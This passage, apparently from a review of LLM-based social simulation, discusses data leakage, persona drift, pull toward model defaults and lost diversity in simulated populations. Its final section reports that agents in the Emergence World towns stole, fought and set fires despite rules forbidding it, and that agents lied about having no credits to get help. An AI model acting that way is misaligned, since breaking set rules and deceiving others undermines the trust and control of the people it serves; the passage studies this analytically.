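Mi and colleagues tested MF-LLM on discussions that were not in its fine-tuning data. But the collection dates from 2016 and Qwen2, the backbone model, from 2024, so Qwen2's original training may have included text about the same events. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that text written after an event can give a model information about the outcome even if the exact test question never appears in the training data. A model trained on reports that a rumour was false might make its simulated users sceptical too early. MF-LLM and its baselines used the same backbone, so leakage probably doesn't explain the difference between them, but it could make all of them look more accurate than they would be on new events.

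Sorting test cases by date doesn't always reveal memorisation. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tests LLM forecasts of whether cancer trials will be completed. Comparing results by trial date suggested that the models had not memorised the trials, but every model could name most of them from their registry numbers, even in the newest group.

At each step, the simulators also received the profiles of the people who actually joined the discussion at that point, so their input included information about the future. If opponents of a policy arrive late, their profiles may be enough to turn the simulated crowd against it. SocioVerse2, from another team, also draws its simulated users from the real participants of each event.

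The M²Sim group later made this criticism itself. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenSim, which predicts how many people will respond in each step and chooses them from a pool. With a pool specific to the event, OpenSim had a lower KL divergence than MF-LLM, even though MF-LLM was given the real order of participants (1.14 against 1.25 with Qwen2-1.5B). With an external pool, OpenSim's divergence rose to 2.08. With two newer Qwen models, OpenSim with the external pool was slightly worse than MF-LLM or about equal to it. The external-pool results are more relevant to forecasting, because someone who forecasts a discussion before it begins has no list of its participants.

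A cleaner test uses events from after the model's training. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents ConsumerSim, which simulates how households answer monthly surveys about the economy. It fits only a few numbers to past data and does not change the LLM's weights. By default, a household keeps its previous answer. The base probability of a change is 30% if the LLM judges that the latest news makes a large difference to the household, and 2.25% if it judges the difference to be small. The researchers set these probabilities using data up to December 2022 and tested them on data from January 2023 to September 2026.

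In the test period, ConsumerSim's root mean squared error for the United States was 3.99 index points, barely better than the 4.03 of a standard statistical method that used only past values of the index. Its advantage was larger in the European Union (1.02 against 1.18 for the best alternative) and Japan (1.12 against 1.28). Each forecast covers one month and starts from the last published index, so errors cannot build up as they do in a long discussion.

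### The right curve for the wrong reasons

Suppose the share of supporters among 100 people rises from 40% to 50%. Ten opponents may have changed their minds while everyone else stayed put. Alternatively, 30 supporters may have become opponents while 40 opponents became supporters. It is also possible that nobody changed their mind, and ten opponents left the discussion while ten supporters joined. The curve is the same in all three cases, so fitting a model to the curve alone can't show which one happened. Records of individuals can. In a survey cited by *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), only 8.1% of answers switched sides within ten days.

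ConsumerSim provides direct evidence that this problem occurs in practice. When Lin and colleagues removed the descriptions of who the households were and how the economy affected them, the error in the national index rose only from 3.84 to 3.85. But the simulation largely stopped reproducing changes in the gaps between groups, such as rich and poor or Republicans and Democrats, and the average correlation with the real changes fell from 0.34 to 0.09. Anyone who looked only at the national index would have concluded that the households' circumstances didn't matter.

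The researchers then surveyed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026, after the model's training data ended. ConsumerSim used the first survey and the news to predict the later changes. For changes in the gaps between groups, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.93, or 0.77 without the comparisons between political parties. For changes in individual people, after accounting for where each person started, it was only 0.089. That is more than chance would explain and more than a statistical model achieved with the same information (0.034), but far too little to predict what a particular person will do.

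Developers can penalise unrealistic solutions when they fit a simulation to data. *CityReal* (2026) adjusts text in the agents' prompts until a simulated city matches population statistics, and penalises adjustments that make individuals implausible or the population less diverse. These penalties rule out some bad explanations of the statistics, but several plausible and diverse populations may still fit, so a match doesn't show which explanation is true.

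### Policies nobody has tried

Governments and companies mostly want to simulate policies they have not tried, which is where a model fitted to the past is least reliable. Suppose records show that unemployed bookkeepers receive one rejection a month and lower their salary demands by 1% each time. The rejections might be discouraging them, or they might be running out of savings. Both explanations predict a fall of 6% after six months. Now suppose the government introduces a benefit that fully replaces lost income. Demands would still fall by 6% if discouragement was the cause, but would not fall at all if money was the cause. Because rejections and lost income always occurred together in the old records, we cannot tell which explanation is right from those records, or from a simulator that reproduces them perfectly.

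Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. People form expectations about policy, so their responses may change when the policy does. Employers who expect applicants to hold out longer under the new benefit might raise their first offers, and the old pattern of rejections would then no longer hold. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies the critique to its own method, but also cites an argument that estimates from past data remain usable for changes so small that the public is slow to notice them. So a simulator fitted to existing benefits is more credible for a 2% rise than for a new kind of benefit.

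Experiments would help to separate discouragement from lack of money, but they can't always show what would have happened to a particular person under a different policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that causal models can agree on the results of all interventions and still disagree about this. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) therefore argues that simulations used for policy need an explicit causal framework as well as plausible behaviour.

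Mi and colleagues used MF-LLM to simulate interventions against a rumour. The first, at step 34, slowed the rumour only temporarily, while a second at step 80 kept it suppressed. They present this as a way to test interventions before using them, but the real discussion provides no outcome to compare with either result. The M²Sim paper, by contrast, states that its accuracy measures do not establish whether interventions work in reality.

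LLMs may have an advantage over purely statistical models here. They are trained on text about many policies in many countries, so they might predict a reaction that is absent from the fitted data. That is reasonable to hope for, but accuracy on ordinary Weibo discussions is no evidence of it. A better test would train a simulator on records from before a real reform and compare its predictions with what people did afterwards.

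### Where the data can come from

Social media traces are the cheapest source. The Weibo collection was free to use, and training MF-LLM's two models took 138 hours on a machine with two graphics cards. But traces show people only when they post, so a researcher can't tell someone who silently changed their mind from someone who lost interest. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DEBATE* that a chain of replies doesn't necessarily reveal what each person had read or how their opinion developed.

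Repeated surveys of the same people record individual change, but they are scarcer. Most empirical studies of opinion use surveys from a single point in time, according to *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026). Lin and colleagues paid participants $0.60 for each of the first two waves and $0.80 for the third. The payments came to about $2,900, or less than $3 per person who completed all three waves, but 48% of the original 1,999 participants dropped out. Long-term change is much harder to record because researchers have to wait for it to happen. *Americans' Changing Lives*, a survey that began in 1986, had reached only six waves by 2019, with gaps of three to ten years.

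Larger models may not soon make up for the lack of such data. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) had language models predict respondents' answers in the 2019 wave from their earlier answers. Accuracy improved more slowly with model size than on most tasks with opinion surveys and psychological experiments. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

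Laboratory experiments offer the most control. For *DEBATE*, Chuang and colleagues had groups of four strangers discuss controversial topics, and collected a private rating of each person's opinion before and after. Since the participants met only through the study's interface, the researchers know every message each person saw. The final data cover 2,788 people in 697 groups. Paying all 2,832 recruits $10 an hour for sessions of 25 to 30 minutes would cost roughly $12,000 to $14,000.

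Without training, the simulated groups converged on a shared opinion much more strongly than the human ones. Fine-tuning on the human messages reduced this excess, even for groups and topics not in the training data, but simulated individuals still changed their opinions differently from human ones. The data are also limited to short sessions. Half an hour with strangers may show how a person responds to an argument, but it can't show whether the new opinion lasts until the following week, or how six months of job rejections change someone.

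## How changing agents drift from the people they represent

Chuang and colleagues found in *DEBATE* that untrained agents agree with one another faster than people do. This is an example of drift, which happens when agents move away from the people or personas they represent for reasons the researcher does not intend to model. Researchers use the word for three patterns. An agent can lose its persona, so that a sceptic no longer sounds like one. Agents can move towards the model default, which is how the backbone model tends to behave whatever the persona. The population can also lose its diversity.

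### One rule that produces all three patterns

Suppose that opinions on some policy run from 0 to 100, and that each agent moves 5% of the way to the model default in every round:

*next opinion* = *opinion* + 0.05 × (*default* − *opinion*)

This rule is an illustration, not a finding about any particular model. One agent's persona gives it an opinion of 20, another's gives it 80, and the default is 60. After the first round, the agents are at 22 and 79. Each round leaves 95% of the distance to the default, so about 36% remains after 20 rounds (0.95^20). The agents are then at 45.7 and 67.2, and the firm opponent of the policy has become almost neutral. The average opinion has moved from 50 to 56.4, towards the default. The gap between the agents has shrunk from 60 to about 21.5, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) has fallen to about 13% of its initial value.

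The patterns can also occur separately, as the other rows of this table show.

| What the agents do over 20 rounds | Agent that starts at 20 | Agent that starts at 80 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 5% per round towards the default of 60 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 56.4 | 21.5 |
| Move 5% per round towards the group's average | 39.2 | 60.8 | 50 | 21.5 |
| Swap opinions | 80 | 20 | 50 | 60 |

Agents that influence only each other lose as much diversity as agents that move to the model's default, and only the average distinguishes the two cases. If the default were 50, the average would be the same in both. When the agents swap opinions, both lose their personas completely, but the average and the gap stay the same. A test for drift therefore has to compare each agent with its persona and the population with its starting point. It also needs an estimate of the default, which researchers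 usually get by asking the model the same question without a persona.

Many simulators repeat the persona in every prompt, which may pull the agent back toward it. If this pull is also 5% per round, each agent settles halfway between its persona and the default. The agent that started at 20 settles at 40 and the other at 70, so the gap between them stops shrinking at 30. Repeating the persona can thus limit drift without preventing it, and how much it helps depends on the relative strength of the two pulls.

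### Agents that lose their personas

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies in which models gradually stopped following their instructions during a conversation. One study found significant drift within eight rounds, and another found that models eventually returned to their default way of responding. This may happen because the persona makes up less of the prompt as the conversation grows. A 200-word persona is half of a 400-word prompt but only 2% of a 10,000-word one. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites the argument that a model talking without a human partner converges to the character that its training reinforced most. The two explanations are compatible, since a fading persona would explain why an agent drifts and the training would explain the direction. The eight-round result comes from LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, so newer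 models may hold a persona for longer.

*SPASM* (2026) measures this kind of drift by asking an agent the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during a conversation. The drift score is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and new answers. The score measures how much the answers have changed, but not whether the agent had a reason to change them. For example, it would also rise if the bookkeeper from the simulated job market received an offer and cheered up.

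*MicroVerse* records how agents change their own personas. Ng and colleagues placed 25 agents, all run on Claude Haiku 4.5, on a desert grid of 50 by 50 cells. The agents lose water at every step and die when they run out. They can search for supplies, trade, talk or attack one another. Their personas range from deeply helpful to ruthless, and each lists values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The only moral boundary listed for Vell, a poisoner, is that she will not kill a child. As in Smallville, agents reflect once the importance ratings of their new memories reach a threshold. The reflection prompt contains an agent's original and current identities, and the agent can edit only the current one.

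The main experiment varied scarcity by making agents lose 1, 2 or 3 units of water per step, with three runs of up to 300 steps at each level. Over the nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, of which 27 (24%) concerned self-deception, more than any other subject. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The reflection prompt doesn't mention self-deception, but it asks agents to compare two versions of themselves and decide whether they have changed, which may well encourage such confessions. In one run, a water trader called Hale completed no trades but revised its identity five times, and ended up describing itself as "capable of self-deception".

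In a separate test, Ng and colleagues varied the reflection threshold, with one run of 40 steps per setting. Five agents revised their identities at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. The first revisions also came later as the threshold rose, on average at steps 18.6, 27 and 35. These differences largely follow from the setup, because a higher threshold gives agents fewer opportunities to revise.

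The study doesn't show why the identities changed. Ruthless agents that promise to protect others may be responding to the desert, to the side-by-side display of their two identities, or to the model's training to be helpful and harmless. A condition without personas would help separate these explanations, but Ng and colleagues have not run one yet. The shift toward protecting others is also smaller than the raw counts suggest. In one run with the lowest water loss, the ruthless agents gained a net nine boundaries, but only one of these protected other agents.

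Deaths complicate the comparison between levels of scarcity. In the first run at each level, nine agents changed their boundaries when water loss was lowest, and four did at each of the higher levels. But every agent died at the higher levels, which cut short their chances to change, so the difference doesn't show that hardship stabilises identities. There were only a few runs, all with the same 25 characters, and the classification of boundaries depended partly on one coder's corrections. Agents also may not act on the boundaries they state. The environment doesn't enforce them, and Ng and colleagues did not test whether agents that promised honesty became more honest. *MicroVerse* is useful for recording how personas change, but so far it provides little evidence about the causes.

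### The pull of the model default

Two early studies found that simulated discussions tend to end near the model's own opinion. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had Republican and Democrat agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, whose whole persona was "You are an American", represented the model's default view. After each cycle of replies, the agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 40 debates per topic and reported the results for GPT-3.5, but two other models showed similar patterns.

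The default agent kept its position, and the partisans moved towards it. On three of the four topics it was closer to the Democrat, so the Republican moved much further. The partisans moved in the same direction when the default agent was absent, so its persuasion alone cannot explain the shift. Republicans also became more moderate when they talked only to other Republicans. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England in which supporters of the same party discussed government policy and became more polarised. The comparison is loose because the topics and the country differ, but the simulated groups moved in the opposite direction from the human ones.

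The explanation is much more convincing because the researchers also tested it by changing the default. They asked a partisan agent 100 questions, collected 20 answers to each, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers, and repeated the debates with the original personas. Training on a Republican's answers made all three agents less concerned about climate change and more concerned about illegal immigration, and training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. Since the personas had not changed, the difference must have come from the weights.

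Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, studied larger groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents. The agents discussed questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reported an opinion, which a classifier placed on a scale from −2 to 2. The agents' opinions started evenly spread across the scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. The table shows averages over 15 topics for agents that kept a full record of past events.

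| Claim and instruction | Final average | Final standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, no extra instruction | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False claim, strong confirmation bias | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True claim, no extra instruction | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True claim, strong confirmation bias | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without an extra instruction, agents mostly ended up rejecting the false claims, regardless of their personas. They accepted true claims less firmly than they rejected false ones, so their final opinions also depended on how the researchers phrased the claim. Instructing agents to believe only information that supported their existing beliefs restored most or all of the spread of opinions. But if agents keep their opinions because they were instructed to, their behavior is not evidence of how stubborn real people are.

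In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican agent gradually shifted to the neutral position while Democrat and neutral agents stayed roughly where they were. The paper attributes attitude shifts partly to group dynamics like those among people. The 5% rule offers a simpler explanation for the asymmetry. If the default lies near the neutral and Democrat positions, only the Republican agent has far to move.

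To separate the two influences, researchers have to measure both in the same conversations. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, did this for six models and 12 topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Two agents argued for five rounds and reported their opinions on a scale from −2 to 2 after each. Leaving out random noise and the gradual weakening of each effect over time, their model of how far an agent moves in one round is

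*shift* = *a* · (*partner* − *own*) + *b* · (*default* − *own*) + *c* · (2 − *own*) + *d* · (*opening* − *own*)

where each word stands for an opinion, and *a* to *d* are strengths estimated from the conversations. The first term is the influence of the partner, and the second is the pull of the default. The third is a tendency to agree with any statement, which the researchers detected by also asking the question in negated form. An agent that agrees both that pizza is better than sushi and that it isn't has this tendency. The last term applies only to the agent that speaks second, and measures how strongly the other agent's opening position attracts it.

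Of the four terms, the pull of the default was the best single predictor of opinion shifts in all six models. The partner's influence usually came second, although its estimated effect tended to be larger than the default's in the two most capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. These two models also changed their opinions least, and paired Grok agents stayed about as far apart as they had started. Brockers and colleagues caution that the partner's share is large partly because the biases were small, and that the models differ in more than capability. The result still suggests that the early studies of GPT-3.5 overstate how much newer models drift. A constant 5% per round also gets the timing wrong, because most of the movement happened in the first round. A researcher who discards the early rounds as a warm-up will therefore start measuring after most of the drift has happened.

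*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found a strong pull in a similar analysis of larger groups and somewhat newer open models. The researchers simulated networks of 30 Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. They compared mathematical models in which an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its initial opinion and a default shared by all agents. The simplest version with a default has the same form as the 5% rule, and it predicted some of the discussions better than any of the more complicated versions.

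Adding the default reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. Gemma's improvement was between these two, except on climate change, where the error increased slightly. In the most complete model, the default had at least seven times the weight of the initial opinion for every combination of LLM and topic, even though the prompts kept repeating that opinion to the agents. With this ratio and no influence from neighbours, the gap of 60 in the worked example would eventually shrink to about 7.

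However, adding the default hardly improved predictions of the variance. Probine and colleagues therefore provide much stronger evidence that the default pulls the average than that this pull explains how diversity disappears. They also note that the estimated default may include side effects of the prompts and of the program that converted posts into numbers. Each combination of model and topic had only eight test runs.

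Agents may even change their answers without hearing from anyone. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents exam questions on which they disagreed. When the agents reconsidered with no information about the others, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same in this control, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer once the agents could see the others' choices. The agents did influence one another, but without the control, a researcher would have attributed far too many changes to that influence.

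### Training agents to keep their personas

Developers can also train the backbone model to hold on to a persona. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that simulated patients with depression often become cheerful after a few encouraging replies. They simulated patients, students and conversation partners in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns, and used an LLM judge to measure consistency in three ways:

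- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of an agent's lines that fit its persona.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that contradict nothing the agent has said before.
- **Q&A consistency** is the share of questions about the persona for which the dialogue so far implies the right answer.

The measures can differ widely. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. It almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its lines didn't fit its assigned persona. Checking the transcript only for contradictions would have missed this.

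The researchers then used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward in reinforcement learning. Compared with the untrained model, the score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and it stayed high in longer dialogues. As in judged retraining, an LLM judge provided both the reward and the main measure of success. Human raters also found an improvement, but this is weak evidence because they rated only ten dialogues and often disagreed about what was consistent.

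*Point of Order* (2025) instead fine-tuned models on records of real people's civic deliberations. It tested how well a classifier could tell which person a simulated speaker represented, early and late in a long simulation. Between the two points, the classifier's accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 without fine-tuning and 0.080 with it. Fine-tuning improved stability in 12 of 18 comparisons. When the fine-tuned speakers did change, they often became easier to recognise, which is the opposite of a persona fading as the prompt grows. The proposed explanation is that the growing transcript increasingly resembled the training transcripts.

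A third approach gives agents different defaults. Brockers and colleagues sorted Telegram messages about climate change into five levels of agreement and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mixtral on each. The opinion an agent gravitated toward then depended on the one it started with. An agent meant to disagree strongly with the need for climate action stayed on that side, unlike agents on the other models. This preserves differences between agents, but those differences come from a set of Telegram messages, and the researchers tested the method on only one topic.

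### Populations that become too alike

Agents often vary too little from the start. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 influential studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with data about people, and all of these checked the agents' average behaviour, but only nine checked the variance. Most of those nine found less variance than among people, and none claimed a match. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions for which diversity matters a lot, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both the average and the variance.

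Wu and colleagues call this the "average persona" problem and trace it to training, which rewards a model for predicting common statements but does little to reward unusual ones. In an earlier study, for example, GPT-4 played a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. It favoured the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than they did.

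A simulated population with the right average but too little variance can still produce the wrong group outcome. Mark Granovetter's threshold model, which the review cites, illustrates this. Suppose 100 workers are deciding whether to strike, and each joins once enough others have joined. If one worker needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99, each new striker brings in another until all 100 are on strike. The average threshold is 49.5, but if every worker had exactly that threshold, the strike would never begin.

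Some questions don't depend on such differences. Schelling's model, for example, produces segregation even when all households have the same preferences. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the variance along with the average, and limiting claims to broad group patterns when variance is too low. The 21 studies they reviewed are prominent work rather than a random sample, and most used older models. The review also compares agents with people but doesn't track how variance changes during a run, so it provides more evidence of low diversity than of diversity being lost.

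Diversity can also disappear between runs. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), pairs of agents repeatedly tried to choose the same name from a list, with their earlier games in the prompt. The populations settled on a shared name without central instruction, as one would expect from how people settle on conventions. But for three pairs of names, the same name won all 40 runs, although luck should largely decide the winner if the names are equally good: M beat Q, X beat Y, and Alice beat Bob. Only F and J were close, with 24 wins for F, which is compatible with chance.

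Sampling drift, the random change that lets one strategy take over a small population, can explain why one name wins in each run, but not why the same name wins in all 40 runs. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they preferred A before playing any games, and the populations settled on A. A researcher who got the same result in all 40 runs might conclude that the result was robust, when it reflected a preference in the backbone model used in every run.

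More varied personas may not solve this problem. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents judged statements about medicines over ten rounds. When all agents used the same Llama 3.1 model, giving them different social roles, such as physician or mathematician, roughly doubled how much they changed their beliefs per round. But their beliefs mostly moved back and forth, and agreement in the population hardly changed. When the researchers also ran some agents on versions of Llama fine-tuned for different fields, only about 70% of agents initially shared the most common belief. That share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, but never reached the level in the single-model population.

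These results suggest that different models add a kind of diversity that role labels don't. The comparison is limited, though, because 65% of the single-model runs with roles started in complete agreement and could not have converged further. The roles were also short labels rather than detailed personas. Because the statements were either true or false, some of the added diversity may just be errors, such as a chemistry model getting a medical question wrong. Savcisens and colleagues had no human participants, so it is unclear whether the mixed population disagreed in the way real people do.

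Diversity among agents can therefore be low before the first round and fall further as they talk, even if the model's weights don't change. In simulators that also update the backbone model, model collapse would reduce diversity further, because repeated retraining removes rare behaviour.

### People change too

Real people also change their minds, conform and converge, so these behaviors alone don't make a simulated population unrealistic. To be realistic, its agents should change as fast as the people they represent and in the same direction.

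Suppose the two agents in the worked example represent real people who also started at 20 and 80. If a later survey finds these people at 40 and 65, the drifting agents are wrong by about 4 points on average, and agents with fixed opinions are wrong by 17.5. If the people are at 22 and 79, the drifting agents are wrong by about 18 points and the fixed ones by 1.5. If the two people have moved apart, to 10 and 90, the drifting agents are wrong by 29 points and the fixed ones by 10. We therefore can't tell which design is more realistic without surveying the people again.

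The existing comparisons suggest that agents without special training often fail to match people in how much their opinions change and in which direction. Agents' opinions can shift substantially within a single exchange, whereas people surveyed twice within ten days rarely switched sides. The simulated Republicans moderated one another, while the real English partisans became more extreme. Training on human conversations helps, but *DEBATE* also shows that simulating a whole discussion, in which agents respond to one another's generated messages, is harder than predicting the next opinion from what real participants wrote.

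The same standard applies to methods that hold personas fixed. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training treats identity as static and may penalise justified changes. A simulated patient who recovers from depression after one kind sentence is unrealistic, but so is one who feels exactly the same after a year of successful treatment, and the second patient would get a perfect score for prompt-to-line consistency. A fixed persona is probably a good approximation for a half-hour conversation. Over a simulated year, it implies that a bookkeeper remains a confident negotiator no matter how many employers say no. A developer needs data on real job seekers to support that claim, just as they would to support any particular rate of change.

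## Working out why a simulated society changed

When salary demands fall in a simulated job market, the cause could be the rejections agents receive, their conversations, their drift toward the model's default behavior, or a single phrase in the prompt. If rejections caused the fall, a policy that reduces them should keep wages up, but if the prompt caused it, the simulation has no bearing on the policy.

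### Why the causes are hard to find

An LLM simulation has no written rule that a researcher could read to learn why an agent lowered its demand. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, call a model "phenomenal" if it reproduces a pattern but contains no information about what produces the pattern in reality. They borrow the example of a slide rule, which multiplies correctly but not the way most people do. A phenomenal model can still be useful for prediction where its predictions can be checked, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it can't be used to test a new intervention because it lacks the relevant causal structure.

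Agents' explanations of their actions aren't enough to establish why a simulated society changed. SocioVerse2, the simulator by Zhang and colleagues, stores a first-person explanation with every action. In its simulation of residential segregation in Chicago, one household gives "safety offsets low own-group share" as its reason for moving. The LLM generates this explanation as it generates any other text, so it shows what a mover might plausibly say, but the choice may have had another cause.

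A better test is to remove the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues also did this. They started from the 2010 census, moved 15% of households at random, and had an LLM decide over 15 steps which households would move again. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for two groups to be spread evenly. In one part of the city, the index for Black and White residents rose by 0.110 with the normal prompt, back towards its census value, but fell by 0.033 when the prompt left out race. Racial information therefore affected the moves, whatever reasons the agents gave.

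The simulated segregation of Chicago depended heavily on assumptions that Zhang and colleagues supplied, so it doesn't show that the LLM discovered how the city became segregated. They write that differences in preference between racial groups arose without any hand-coded rule, but they had given each type of household an ideal share of neighbours from its own group, based on published studies. They had also limited how many households could move, and without these limits segregation overshot the census values.

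Finding the cause is harder still when several things change at once. If job seekers accumulate memories, rewrite their personas and copy successful neighbours in the same run, any of these could lower their salary demands. Each can also influence the others. For example, a rejection may change one agent's persona, and other agents may then copy its new behaviour.

A small difference can also change the whole outcome. In Granovetter's strike example, the workers' thresholds ran from 0 to 99, and all 100 went on strike. If the worker who needed one other striker needs two instead, only one worker strikes, even though the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. In an LLM simulation, one randomly chosen word could have a similar effect. So if a researcher runs two memory designs once each and gets a strike in only one of them, they can't tell whether memory made the difference.

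### Whether agents carry out the intended model

Sometimes a researcher knows exactly what the agents are supposed to do. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) used two established models of opinion dynamics as references. In the DeGroot model, each agent adopts the average opinion of its neighbours. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, each agent averages only the opinions that are close enough to its own, which can leave the population divided into camps. The researchers had LLM agents carry out the same processes in words.

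1. The LLM turns each agent's opinion, a number between −1 and 1, into a short post that fits the agent's persona.
2. The program selects the posts of the neighbours whose opinions count under the reference model.
3. The LLM reads these posts and writes the agent's new opinion.
4. The LLM converts the new opinion back into a number.

The error is the distance between this number and the one the reference model gives for the same starting point. Ju and colleagues average it over agents and time steps, and define a simulation's sensitivity as

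*sensitivity* = | *average error with the original prompt* − *average error with a slightly changed prompt* |

Suppose an agent's two neighbours have opinions of 0.2 and 0.6, so the DeGroot model gives 0.4. The LLM agent's new opinion is 0.5 with one prompt and 0.7 when the prompt has an extra space. The errors are 0.1 and 0.3, and the sensitivity is 0.2.

Ju and colleagues wrote prompts that approximated the intended dynamics, but how well they did so depended strongly on the prompt. Even minor changes in wording and whitespace affected the results. They conclude that without a reference model, nobody can know in advance what a seemingly meaningless change to a prompt will do. This is a serious problem because researchers mostly want to use LLM agents where no adequate reference model exists.

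The measure can also understate the instability. If the second prompt had led to an opinion of 0.3, both errors would have been 0.1 and the sensitivity zero, although the opinions differ by 0.2. Each test step starts from a state that the reference model produced, so the measure doesn't capture how errors build up when agents continue from their own earlier opinions. However, the study dates from 2024, and newer models may be less sensitive to whitespace.

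SocioVerse2 got a more favourable result with ten classic agent-based models, including Schelling's. It scored each run by how closely the outcomes matched the average of ten runs with the original rules, where 1 is a perfect match. Because of chance variation, separate runs with the original rules scored 0.911 on average, while runs with three different LLMs scored between 0.885 and 0.900. The comparison did not test different wordings of the same prompt content, so it doesn't contradict the finding about sensitivity.

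In another test, Zhang and colleagues described the neighbourhood in Schelling's model more fully and gave the agents traits such as patience and a cost of moving. The agents ended in the same segregated pattern, but it took until step 18 instead of step 12 for all of them to be satisfied. This difference matters for research on how fast a society changes, though not for research on the final pattern alone.

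### Five towns with different backbone models

The backbone model may matter more than the wording of the prompt. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated five towns with the same rules, roles and starting conditions. Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models.

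The agents could visit more than 40 places and use more than 120 tools, though some tools worked only in certain places. They had to earn energy to stay alive. At the town hall they could propose new rules, which needed 70% of the vote to pass. The existing rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the program still let agents steal, throw punches and set fire to buildings. The table combines the paper's survival figures with the crime counts in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account of the experiment.

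| Backbone model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Agents voted on 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All agents died within seven days because they neglected to earn energy |
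| All four models | 3 | 352 | Crime rose steeply, then levelled off after seven agents had died |

The crime totals can mislead because they depend on how long each town lasted and how active its agents were. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it lasted almost four times as long, and both had about 46 crimes a day. The GPT-5-mini town had hardly any crime, but only because its agents did little of anything before they died. The counts are also uncertain, since the paper's breakdown by agent for the mixed town adds up to 237 crimes, not 352.

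The towns rank differently on deception. Akkil and colleagues had an LLM flag possible deception and then checked the flagged statements against the program's records. The Claude town, which had no crimes, had 18 confirmed cases of an agent making a false claim about its resources when asking for help, more than any other town. Typically the agent claimed to have no credits left. The mixed town had 7 cases, the Grok town 4 and the Gemini town 3.

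Both accounts state that the researchers ran each town several times and that the overall outcomes were consistent, but they give figures for only one "representative" run per town and omit the number of runs. If survival were a coin toss, two towns would end differently half the time, so a single run of each is weak evidence that the backbone model matters. With the same odds, one town would survive all of five runs and the other die out in all five only about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5^10). The unpublished runs could therefore provide strong evidence that the model matters.

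Even then, the comparison wouldn't show which property of a model was responsible. Grok agents may have been more aggressive, worse at planning or more inclined to treat the town as a game. The towns also received live news and weather, and agents could search the internet. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute behaviour cleanly to the agents' influence on one another, though they say researchers can switch these feeds off. They present the results as illustrations, not as causal claims or a ranking of models. All four models were cheaper variants, not their makers' strongest.

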